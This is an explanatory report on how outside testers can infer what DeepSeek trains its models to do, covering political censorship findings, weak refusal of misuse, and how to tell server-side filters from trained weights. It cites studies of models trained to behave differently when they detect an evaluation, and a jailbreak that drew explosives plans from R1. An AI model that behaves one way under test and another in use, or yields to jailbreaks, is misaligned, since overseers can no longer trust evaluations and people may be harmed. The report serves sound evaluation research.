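# Inferring a developer's operative alignment target from outside evaluations of its models: the case of DeepSeek

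## What an operative alignment target is, and why DeepSeek is a hard case

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. Outside testers keep reporting two things about these models. The first is political conformity, meaning that on questions sensitive in China, such as the status of Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the models tend to refuse, evade or give the Chinese government's answer. For instance, *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, by the newsletter writer nankezhou, lists official narratives and censorship among the product's significant risks, though it is one user's checklist and not a controlled test. The second is unreliable misuse refusal, meaning that the models do not consistently decline, as they should, requests for help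 with serious harm such as weapons, cybercrime or fraud. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse) can make the R1 model produce plans for making explosives.

DeepSeek's models avoid discussing Tiananmen but not explosives, which seems to reveal the company's priorities. On this reading, DeepSeek evidently knows how to make a model avoid a topic, so it could have made its models avoid explosives too. Because it didn't, it must care about pleasing Beijing and not much about misuse.

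People draw the same kind of inference from a developer's silence. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article on the company's V3.2 model, says the model probably isn't capable enough to be dangerous but calls that "no reason to skip safety testing". This assumes that DeepSeek skipped it. Digitimes, citing a South China Morning Post story based on unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of the most serious risks and released no details. The evaluation's scope and date aren't public, so it may not have covered V3.2, but a company can test its models without saying so.

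### Stated and operative targets

A developer's stated target is the behaviour it publicly says it aims for. Its operative alignment target is the behaviour it actually aims for in its training and deployment choices, which may differ from the stated target.

Suppose a telephone helpline promises on its website that staff will stay on the line until they have solved the caller's problem, but its managers pay a bonus for every call that ends within four minutes. The stated target is solving problems, and the operative target is short calls. A customer who has been hurried off the phone five times knows how the helpline behaves, but she hasn't seen the bonus scheme. Calls could be just as short without a bonus if three people were trying to serve two hundred callers, and in that case nobody would be aiming at short calls.

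People who test a language model from outside see its answers, as customers do. The target lies in the instructions to data labellers, the choice of training examples and the filter settings, and developers disclose little of this.

DeepSeek has said little publicly about its alignment target. Its public account of how it trains models has one sentence on the subject, which says that it constructs special safety data "to align the model with human values". Guo and colleagues name helpfulness and harmlessness as the aims of R1's last training stage. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company zero on whether it has a policy on which behaviours it permits, restricts or prohibits in its models. It does give DeepSeek a point for stating desired characteristics, based on those two aims. The aims rule out little, since either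 a refusal to discuss Tiananmen or a frank answer could count as harmless to somebody.

On 3 December 2026 the company added a risk policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts unreleased models into three tiers by comparing their capabilities with those of the strongest existing models. Models in the upper two tiers need approval from a new ethics committee before DeepSeek publishes them for download. This is a much fuller statement about misuse than "human values", but its four areas don't include political answers. The policy also came after every model that outsiders have tested, so it can't show what DeepSeek was aiming at when it trained them.

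Longer documents would not settle the question either. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, saw a persistent gap across the industry between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

Several groups, including regulators, have to make the inference anyway, although regulators' early decisions on DeepSeek did not depend on it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked or banned the app on government devices, and attributes this to worries about data management. A government can judge where user data goes without a theory of what the company trains its models to do, but it needs one to guess whether the next model will be safer or whether a new rule would change anything.

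DeepSeek's intent matters in practice to a buyer who builds a product on one of its models. If the company trained the official answers in on purpose, the buyer should expect them on every topic Chinese officials care about, including topics nobody thought to test. If they came in by accident, the pattern may be patchier. Researchers who compare developers may also want to explain a low score, but the cause need not be specific to China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

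### How a model comes to behave as it does

A model acquires its behaviour in stages, and the developer makes choices at each one. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reasons at length before it answers. It is a good example because Guo and colleagues describe its training step by step.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the collection for V3, the model underneath R1, as 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Guo and colleagues describe the material as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and say some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The developer chooses which text and languages to include and what to discard. DeepSeek reports filtering for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible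 infringement. It also reports using algorithms and manual review to reduce the effect of statistical bias on "the model's values", which requires someone to decide what counts as bias. But a developer can also take the web more or less as it finds it, in which case earlier censorship shapes the model without the developer having decided anything.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised examples, which pair questions with the answers the developer wants. A developer can write the official line on Taiwan into these answers, just as it can write in refusals to help with explosives. R1's main set held about 800,000 examples, of which roughly half were mathematics, a quarter were code, and some 178,000 were general queries. For subjects such as factual questions and questions about the model itself, DeepSeek reused part of the set it had made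 for V3, so a behaviour seen in R1 may come from a decision DeepSeek made for V3.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. For mathematics and code the score is mostly a check on whether the answer is right. For general questions Guo and colleagues used reward models, which are separate models that have learned to score answers:

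- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 itself picked the better answer in each pair, so V3's preferences fed into R1.
- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe", according to what Guo and colleagues call "predefined safety guidelines".

Each general question belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching model scored it. The guidelines for the safety labels are probably the closest thing to a written operative target, but the main text of the paper does not reproduce them. Without them, an outside reader can't tell whether "unsafe" covers a recipe for explosives, a frank answer about Tiananmen, or both.

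The developer also chooses how long to train on these scores. R1's second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used general questions and reward models only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues say they kept this phase short because, with more steps, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. So a short period of safety training does not by itself indicate indifference to safety.

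The last stage is filtering, which happens outside the model. A developer that offers a model through its own app or API (an interface through which other programs send requests) can check what goes in and what comes out. DeepSeek calls its checks the risk control system, which matches keywords and has a second model review the exchange. In the company's own evaluation, Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate without this system, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as superior with it. At this stage the developer chooses the keywords, the second model's instructions, and whether to share any of the system with people who run the model elsewhere.

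### Weights against hosted service

That last choice matters because DeepSeek publishes open weights. Weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. They carry everything from pretraining and post-training, but not the filters. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese report on the December policy, makes this point about the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers, and adds that the company will now run tests without those safeguards on every model it plans to publish. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same document, notes that approval for the website or API does not automatically permit a download.

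The rules for users differ too. Stanford CRFM records that R1's weights carry the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with no prohibited uses, while the hosted service's terms forbid a range of content. Anyone with the weights can also retrain them, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may undo any protections added during training.

A test on DeepSeek's app therefore measures the model and the filters together, while a test on a downloaded copy measures only the model. If the app refuses a question about Taiwan, the refusal may come from a keyword list rather than from training.

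### The models

DeepSeek spent little on building R1 by its rivals' standards. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. By the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan ahead of a stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). Conclusions about what the company wanted or could afford in January 2025 may therefore not hold for its later models.

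The dates below come from the news index that DeepSeek (2025) publishes beside its V3.2 announcement and has kept up to date. The table starts at V3 and omits the index's experimental releases and some of its minor updates.

| Release | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | General model with 671 billion parameters; R1 starts from its base version |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model |
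| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Update of R1 with higher benchmark scores |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Next version of V3 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Reasoning model for agents, programs that carry out tasks |
| V4 preview | 24 April 2026 | Early release of V4 |
| V4-Pro | 13 August 2026 | General release of the larger V4 model |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Smaller model that also takes images |
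| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Update of V4.1-Flash |

China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) gives the "smaller" model, V4.1-Flash, 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek says the October update brought better benchmark results and shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). The newest entry in the index, dated 13 November 2026, announces a set of functions for outside developers, including "model safety", rather than a model, so DeepSeek now offers some form of safety service separately from the weights.

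Outside testing has kept up better in some areas than in others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American ones. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not refusals or political answers, so it doesn't help settle either of those questions for V4.

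### Five explanations

Each of the following accounts for at least one half of the puzzle, and more than one may be true.

- Chinese regulation: DeepSeek trains for political conformity because Chinese rules demand it, and those rules press less hard on misuse.
- Limited safety resources: DeepSeek put its staff and computing power into capability and had little left over for teaching its models to refuse.
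- A commitment to open source: DeepSeek publishes its weights and regards safeguards as the job of whoever deploys them.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another: DeepSeek's models learned abilities from Western models without learning their caution.
- The language of the training data: Chinese text that censors had already cleaned taught the models the official answers, and nobody at DeepSeek had to aim at them.

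## Choosing a claim about intent that behaviour could support

The statement that DeepSeek wants its models to repeat the official line contains several claims, and some need far more evidence than others. The table lists six claims about a behaviour X, such as giving Beijing's position on Taiwan. Each needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model does X | Repeated tests of a named version, in a known setting and language |
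| Training caused X | The same behaviour in the downloaded weights, where the developer's filters cannot be the cause |
| The developer knew of X and shipped the model anyway | Its own test results, or public complaints that came before a later release |
| The developer trained for X | Guidelines or training examples that reward X, or a pattern too specific to arise by accident |
| It trained for X because the state required it | A rule that covers X, and some sign that the developer would have chosen differently without it |
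| It wants X for its own sake | X continues where no rule demands it, even at a cost to the developer |

Calling a behaviour a developer's operative alignment target means claiming that the developer trained the model to produce it. But training can produce a behaviour that nobody aimed for, even if the developer knows that training caused it and releases the model anyway.

Filters don't fit neatly into this order. If a keyword list on DeepSeek's servers blocks a question, training did not cause the refusal. But somebody wrote the list, so the intention is easier to see than it would be in the model's weights. "Trained for X" therefore has to include "built a filter for X".

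The two findings about DeepSeek also call for different claims. Political conformity is something the models do, so it makes sense to ask whether the company trained for it. Weak refusal of misuse is a missing behaviour, and there is little reason to think that DeepSeek taught R1 to help with explosives. The realistic accusation is that the company knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. DeepSeek's own paper on R1 reports the explosives jailbreak, so the company knew by the time it published that result, though it may not have known when it released R1 in January 2025.

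The five explanations also differ in what they imply about intent. If Chinese regulation is the cause, DeepSeek trained for political conformity because the state required it. If distillation or censored Chinese text is the cause, training produced the behaviour, possibly without anyone intending it. Limited resources or a commitment to open source could lead a company to release a model that it knows refuses too little.

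### How opposite aims can produce the same scores

A model's behaviour depends on at least the developer's target, effort and skill, the data the developer used, and outside constraints such as law. A tester sees only the behaviour. If two different targets could both have produced it, given some combination of the other factors, she cannot tell which one the developer had. The target is then non-identifiable, and running the same test more often will only measure the behaviour more precisely.

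Suppose a model would score d on some test from its pretraining text alone, and the developer wants it to score t. If post-training closes a share k of the gap, where k depends on effort and skill, the final score is d + k(t − d).

Developer A wants a careful and candid model. It pretrained on Chinese text that censors had cleaned and spent little on post-training, so it moved the model only a quarter of the way to its target on each trait. Developer B wants a permissive model that follows the official line. Its pretraining text happened to contain many refusals by a Western model, but it did more post-training and moved the model halfway to its target on each trait.

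| Test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 10 + 0.25 × (90 − 10) = 30% | 50 + 0.5 × (10 − 50) = 30% |
| Share of political questions given the official answer | 90 + 0.25 × (10 − 90) = 70% | 40 + 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 70% |

The two developers have opposite aims on both tests but identical results, which also resemble the pattern people report for DeepSeek. A legal requirement could produce the same result. If a regulator required official answers to at least 70% of political questions, a rich and skilful developer with A's aims would also stop at 70%.

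Something similar happens in real models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, retrained a small version of Meta's Llama model on answers to sensitive questions about China, some from DeepSeek's own service and the rest from Anthropic's Claude. The more DeepSeek answers they used, the further the Llama model's answers moved away from those of other models, a shift they could detect after a single pass through the data. They did this deliberately, to check their measuring method, but a developer that picked up such answers by accident would get a model with the same evasions, and a tester would see no difference between the two models.

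### Two theoretical results

The problem of inferring intent from behaviour is older than language models. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a score for each action that represents what the agent wants. Researchers have long known that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to sort reward functions into groups that a given method cannot separate even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how observing behaviour on several tasks can remove some of this ambiguity.

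Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there is a worse ambiguity when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The agent's policy π, meaning what it does in every situation, is p(R).

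Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π, so it fits every reward function equally well. Even a complete record of what an agent does in every situation therefore can't rule out any theory of what it wants.

Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and showed that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and just acts, and in another it wants exactly what it does, mistakes included. They also showed that for any sensible explanation there is another, about as simple, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans in the opposite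 way.

They illustrate the reverse case with a poker hand. Alice holds a hand that only four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting as if his is better. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite aims. If she wants money, she called because four tens are unlikely and she expects to win. If she wants Bob to like her, she called because his confidence convinced her that he has the tens, and she is happy to let him win.

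For a company, the planner is the whole organisation, including its budget, staff and competence. The argument that DeepSeek could have made its models avoid explosives because it made them avoid Tiananmen depends on both tasks being about equally hard for that planner. They may be, but testing the models can't establish it. A model can avoid Tiananmen by recognising a known topic, whereas to keep refusing requests about explosives it has to resist new jailbreaks as people invent them.

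The result assumes that the observer knows the full policy and starts with no view about how the agent plans. It doesn't show that people are wrong to infer each other's intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann think we can do this because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and they hope a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine. They argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and the comparison of lengths depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. Nobody believes the absurd explanations of DeepSeek, but the theorem is still useful here because it shows that any claim about what the company wants depends partly on assumptions about its competence, which people should state.

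Real testers also see much less than the full policy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studied cases where testers see only a limited set of conversations and the model can pick up some cue that it is being tested. He calls the resulting problem normative indistinguishability. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model's underlying alignment, and P_θ and P_θ′ the probabilities of the test results each would produce. A test can't separate the two if P_θ = P_θ′, so passing it only narrows the model down to a class of compatible policies.

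His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of conversations.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models that act differently depending on a cue linked to testing.
- At least two of those hypotheses agree on everything in the test and differ outside it.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, so the main question is whether such pairs exist in practice. Santos-Grueiro gives two demonstrations. In one, set in a simulated grid, one agent always avoids lava and another takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs of the test version, which always had guardrails, the two failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In a version with guardrails only half the time, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

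He then trained a small Llama model to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced normal use. With the original wording, it was right every time on new prompts. When he paraphrased the instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped printing either label. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to behave differently under test, though here the behaviour depended on the wording of the instructions. He trained it in deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises unintentionally, nor that any DeepSeek model has it.

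Santos-Grueiro says he is not claiming that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception. He also derives that the less information a model has about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use, so evaluators can gain something by making tests look like ordinary use. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* reports a related limit, that language models can pass standard tests and then become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. This matters for models with open weights, which anyone can update.

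All of this is about what a model is like. Inferring the developer's target takes a further step, because the developer may have failed to get the model it wanted.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Too many explanations fit a single test score, but they often predict different changes when one thing varies. In the example above, suppose both developers keep their data and put more work into the next version. If A closes half of each gap, its refusals rise from 30% to 50% and its official answers fall from 70% to 50%. If B closes three quarters, its refusals fall to 20% and its official answers rise to 85%. Comparing versions would reveal their opposite aims. The comparison works less well if the data also changed, or if the two versions share training material, as R1 and V3 do. If a developer publishes the model as it was after pretraining, a tester can measure the starting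 point d directly.

Layers are the parts of the system that could produce a behaviour, mainly the weights and the filters around them. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight chatbots, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on Amazon's cloud, and measured how much each one's answers differed from the others'. R1 stood out clearly on DeepSeek's service but not on Amazon's cloud. Neither version stood out on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. This suggests that something DeepSeek adds to its hosted service caused the difference, which makes accident less likely. But the comparison group was mostly Western models, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say a different group could give a different result. Failing to detect a difference on Amazon's cloud also doesn't prove that the weights are free of political conformity.

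They also claim to detect only a departure from what other models do, not an intention. This caution is sensible, because they found that DeepSeek's service also gave unusual answers to questions about censorship by Meta, an American company, even though those questions have nothing to do with China. A filter that reacts to the word "censorship" or a habit in the model could produce that, but it's hard to believe that anyone at DeepSeek set out to protect Meta.

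Comparing a model's answers across languages helps distinguish what its developer intended from the effects of censored training text. Censored Chinese text should affect Chinese answers most, whereas a developer that wanted the official line everywhere would have reason to train it in every language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares models in the six official UN languages and reports that censorship varies with both model and language. This evidence of intent is imperfect, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

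Comparing developers gives the results that are hardest to interpret, though it seems the most obvious approach. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a Chinese and an American developer differ in law, training data, model design and alignment choices at once. A gap between their models therefore can't show that the law caused it.

To avoid this, Liu and colleagues compared each model's responses to different requests. They asked ten models for help with identical political activities set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Studies of censorship on Chinese social media have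 found a similar concern with collective action.

Such finely targeted behaviour is good evidence against some explanations. General caution about politics would not explain why the model's response depends on which country a request mentions, and simple flattery of the Chinese government would not explain why it refuses a request about a rally in that government's favour. Still, Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which stage of development produced the pattern. Training on text that Chinese censors had already shaped might produce some of the same distinctions.

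Behaviour that takes a lot of work to produce is also informative, because a developer is unlikely to keep working towards something it doesn't want. The 106,000 labelled prompts behind R1's safety reward model took a lot of work, so they are evidence that DeepSeek aimed at something it called safety. Without the labelling guidelines, though, an outsider can't say what that covered.

Open weights also let researchers compare what happens inside models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a method that searches two models for internal features (patterns of activity that represent a concept) and separates those that only one model has. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and in a version of it that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers. Turning the feature up or down made the models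 censor more or less.

They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. It could have come from American text without Meta intending it, and the Chinese feature could have come from Chinese text in the same way. The presence of the Chinese feature in DeepSeek's version also doesn't show that DeepSeek put it there, because DeepSeek started from Alibaba's model.

Training records would help most with the claim that training caused X, though *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a model's bias can only rarely be traced to a single training example, and suggests that the cause usually lies across many. A labelling guideline that marks frank answers about Tiananmen as unsafe would be far better evidence of an aim than any number of web pages. Staff may not have followed the guideline, however, so the best evidence would be the guideline together with the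 examples that people labelled under it.

### Weighing a finding with a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses how much a finding favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose that a model refuses a request about China and grants the same request about Brazil, and that the chance of this is 0.8 if the developer trained for political conformity and 0.1 if the model is merely cautious about politics:

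If the two explanations were equally likely before the finding, the odds afterwards are 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8 to 1, in favour of deliberate training.

The ratio depends on which rival explanation is in the denominator. If censored training text would produce the same refusal with a probability of 0.6, the ratio against that explanation is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. A finding can be strong evidence against general caution as the explanation but almost no evidence against censored text. The DeepSeek calculation later in this report uses this comparison for several findings at once.

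When two explanations predict exactly the same results, the ratio is 1 and the results never change the odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, makes this point and adds that choosing between such explanations makes no practical difference to prediction. This holds only if the explanations make the same predictions about everything. Developers A and B had the same scores, but anyone predicting their next models would need to know which developer was which.

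This is also why the motive at the top of the ladder is hard to establish. As long as Chinese rules apply to everything DeepSeek releases, a company that obeys reluctantly and one that agrees with the rules will both ship models that give official answers. Those answers therefore barely help distinguish the two, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Behaviour could distinguish them only if some release fell outside the rules, or if the company went well beyond what they demand. "The developer trained for X" is therefore about the strongest claim that behaviour can support, and it requires the comparisons above. A claim about law also requires evidence about the law.

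### Whose intent

Even "the developer trained for X" leaves open who the developer is. A company has researchers, managers, legal advisers and people who label data, and they may want different things. A legal adviser might want official answers to avoid a penalty, and a manager might want them because a penalty would delay the launch. An engineer who works on mathematics may never have thought about Taiwan. Some choices have no obvious owner, such as the preferences that R1 acquired from V3 through its helpfulness reward model.

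Liu and colleagues describe a similar division between the state and the company. The Chinese state sets political boundaries and leaves private firms to turn them into working rules. Firms tend to block too much because they risk punishment for blocking too little and lose less by blocking too much. In the researchers' tests, Chinese-developed models also refused some criticism of the government that was unlikely to lead people to organise, although the models could tell criticism from organising. Research on Chinese censorship has found that the state often leaves such criticism online. A model can therefore be stricter than the state, and the reason may be a cautious compliance team rather than political conviction.

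It is safer to define a company's target by what its decisions reward than by what anyone there believes. If the people with authority over the guidelines and filters approve rules that penalise frank answers about Tiananmen, official answers are part of the operative target, whether those people act from patriotism or caution. A company can also have different targets in different layers, for example if its researchers train few restrictions into the weights and its compliance staff add strict filters to the app.

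Individual motives still matter for predicting what would happen if the rules changed. If only DeepSeek's lawyers want its models to give official answers, the models would probably stop giving them under looser rules, but if the founders want those answers too, the models might keep giving them. Outsiders can rarely learn these motives. DeepSeek's new ethics committee does give them an identifiable body to hold responsible for shipping a model that is weak at refusing misuse, though not for the model's political answers.

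## Establishing the political finding: separate the model from the service

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) claimed that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses up to 85% of its responses to suit the CCP. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the committee blamed both automated filtering and biases built into the model. The committee also called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security and accused it of using stolen American technology.

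A percentage like this isn't yet enough to show what DeepSeek trained its models to do. Filters on the company's servers may account for some of it, and any chatbot might refuse some of the questions. The percentage also depends on who chose the questions and how.

### App, API and downloaded weights

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), researchers at the University of Southern California, tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives material Chinese censors have removed, and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China.

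Twelve of the 646 topics (1.9%) got no reply. The API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank for the other eight. On another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's visible reasoning used key terms from the topic but its final answer used none of them.

The error message is good evidence of a filter. A language model only produces text, so it can't make a server reject a request, and somebody at DeepSeek must have set up a check that these four prompts failed. But the message doesn't show which rule applied, and "risk" could cover violence or pornography as well as politics. It also doesn't show what the model would have answered, so a blocked prompt is no evidence about the weights. The blank replies are harder to interpret, because an overloaded server can also return nothing. Sending the same prompts again would help, since a server fault should clear, while a filter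 should usually block them again.

A count of API errors also doesn't measure filtering in the app. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the app's filters can interrupt or overwrite a response about Tiananmen or Taiwan while the user is waiting for it.

The 72 answers without key terms may come from the model, but counting words is a rough way to find suppression. An answer can paraphrase a topic without hiding anything, and an answer that repeats the official position on Taiwan passes because it contains the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues compared the results with 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires, and found no suppression on any of them. But with only 20 topics, there would still be about a 10% chance (0.889 to the power of 20) of seeing no cases even if R1 dropped the key terms on 11.1% of ordinary topics as well. The comparison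 is stronger because R1 also showed no suppression on the 37 Chinese topics about technology, science, the environment and rural life.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's actual answers left out words such as "transparency" and "objective" more often than V3's did. This comparison is weak because two models can phrase things differently for many reasons and DeepSeek trained both. On historical topics, the researchers leave open whether filtering, training data or both shaped the answers.

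A tester can find the cause more directly by putting the same question to DeepSeek's service and to a downloaded copy of the same version.

| DeepSeek's service | Downloaded weights | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error or interrupted answer | Frank answer | A filter on DeepSeek's servers |
| Official answer | Official answer | Training |
| Error or interrupted answer | Official answer | Both |
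| Frank answer | Official answer | A difference in set-up, such as how each host starts the model's reply |

### Screening out ordinary safety refusals

In January 2025 the AI security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek. According to The Washington Times (2025), the firm concluded that even the open-source model reflects CCP policy. A public set of prompts on topics sensitive in China also has 1,156 entries, so it is probably the same set. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 censored a substantial share of those prompts, but that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in which China was only the setting.

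A model with no political conformity would therefore score about 83% on this set if it were as cautious as o3-mini-high. Only about 200 of the questions could distinguish the two models.

Naseh and colleagues call a refusal that most developers' models share "global censorship". Their term for suppression by one model on questions that comparison models answer is "local censorship". They built a new set of prompts to isolate the local kind:

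1. They collected 1,965 articles that China Digital Times had saved after censors deleted them, and used this material to define 96 sensitive topics, including people and historical events.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these topics, and searched large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for questions by real users.
3. They discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
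4. They put the remaining prompts to R1 and kept only those it censored.

On the remaining 10,030 or so English prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave template answers. Of these answers, 97.3% were patriotic statements and 2.7% were plain refusals. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It refused to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

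The screening suits its purpose, because ordinary caution can't easily explain what remains. It will miss some political censorship, though, since a single flag from one American model removes a question. The definition of a template answer is also narrower than political conformity, so Naseh and colleagues don't count an answer in which R1 reasons at length and then gives Beijing's position.

One of the researchers works at GFW Report, a group that studies Chinese internet blocking and so has some interest in finding censorship. The comparison models help guard against this possible bias, since the researchers couldn't simply decide for themselves which refusals were political.

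### The selection trap

Naseh and colleagues then gave the same 10,030 prompts to V3. It produced 1,296 patriotic statements and 48 refusals, together 13.4% of the set, which they describe as a significantly lower rate than R1's. But R1's rate on these prompts is 100% only because they had discarded every prompt that R1 answered properly.

Suppose models A and B each censor 400 of the same 1,000 questions, and 100 questions are censored by both. A tester who keeps only the questions that A censored will report censorship rates of 100% for A and 25% for B. Starting from B's list would reverse the result, although the two models censor equally often.

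In the real set, R1 censored 8,686 prompts that V3 didn't. A fair comparison also needs the number that V3 censored and R1 didn't, but that number is zero because the set includes only prompts that R1 censored. V3's 13.4% censorship rate on this set shows that V3 answers most of the questions to which R1 gives a template response, but it doesn't show which model censors more. Naseh and colleagues also ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud, where the host could add its own filters.

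Any other score on these prompts has the same problem, including R1's lower rates when the researchers translated them out of English.

GPT-4o's questions allow an estimate of R1's censorship rate on prompts that weren't selected based on its answers. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions before anyone saw R1's answers. Machine-written questions make up 10.3% of the final set, or about 1,033 prompts, so R1 must have censored at least about 89% of GPT-4o's questions.

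Naseh and colleagues also made 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 topics, and asked R1 all of them without selecting them by its answers. R1 censored every question on 66 topics. The lowest rate they mention is 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, which puts the overall rate above 94%. They don't describe screening these questions for ordinary safety refusals, but so high a rate on questions about people and historical events is hard to attribute to safety.

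These rates still apply only to topics that Chinese censors had already acted on, because the researchers derived all 96 from deleted articles. Qiu and colleagues also started from China Digital Times, and 103 of their 646 topics concern Covid-19 and public health, presumably because censors removed so much about the pandemic. Topics chosen this way are good for testing whether a model follows the censors, but they would exaggerate how often someone asking about Chinese politics in general would get an official answer.

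Liu and colleagues chose their requests in advance, so the selection did not depend on the model's behaviour. They gave every model the same 216 political and 12 non-political requests, which makes refusal rates comparable across models.

### CAISI's measurement of official narratives

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, instead counted how often a model's answers repeated CCP talking points, whether or not the model refused any questions. It tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4, and reported in September 2025 that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

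*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the test in more detail. CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Mandarin. It ran the models on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filters couldn't have affected the answers. *Red Lines* gives the scores for R1 and R1-0528, and *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives those for V3.1.

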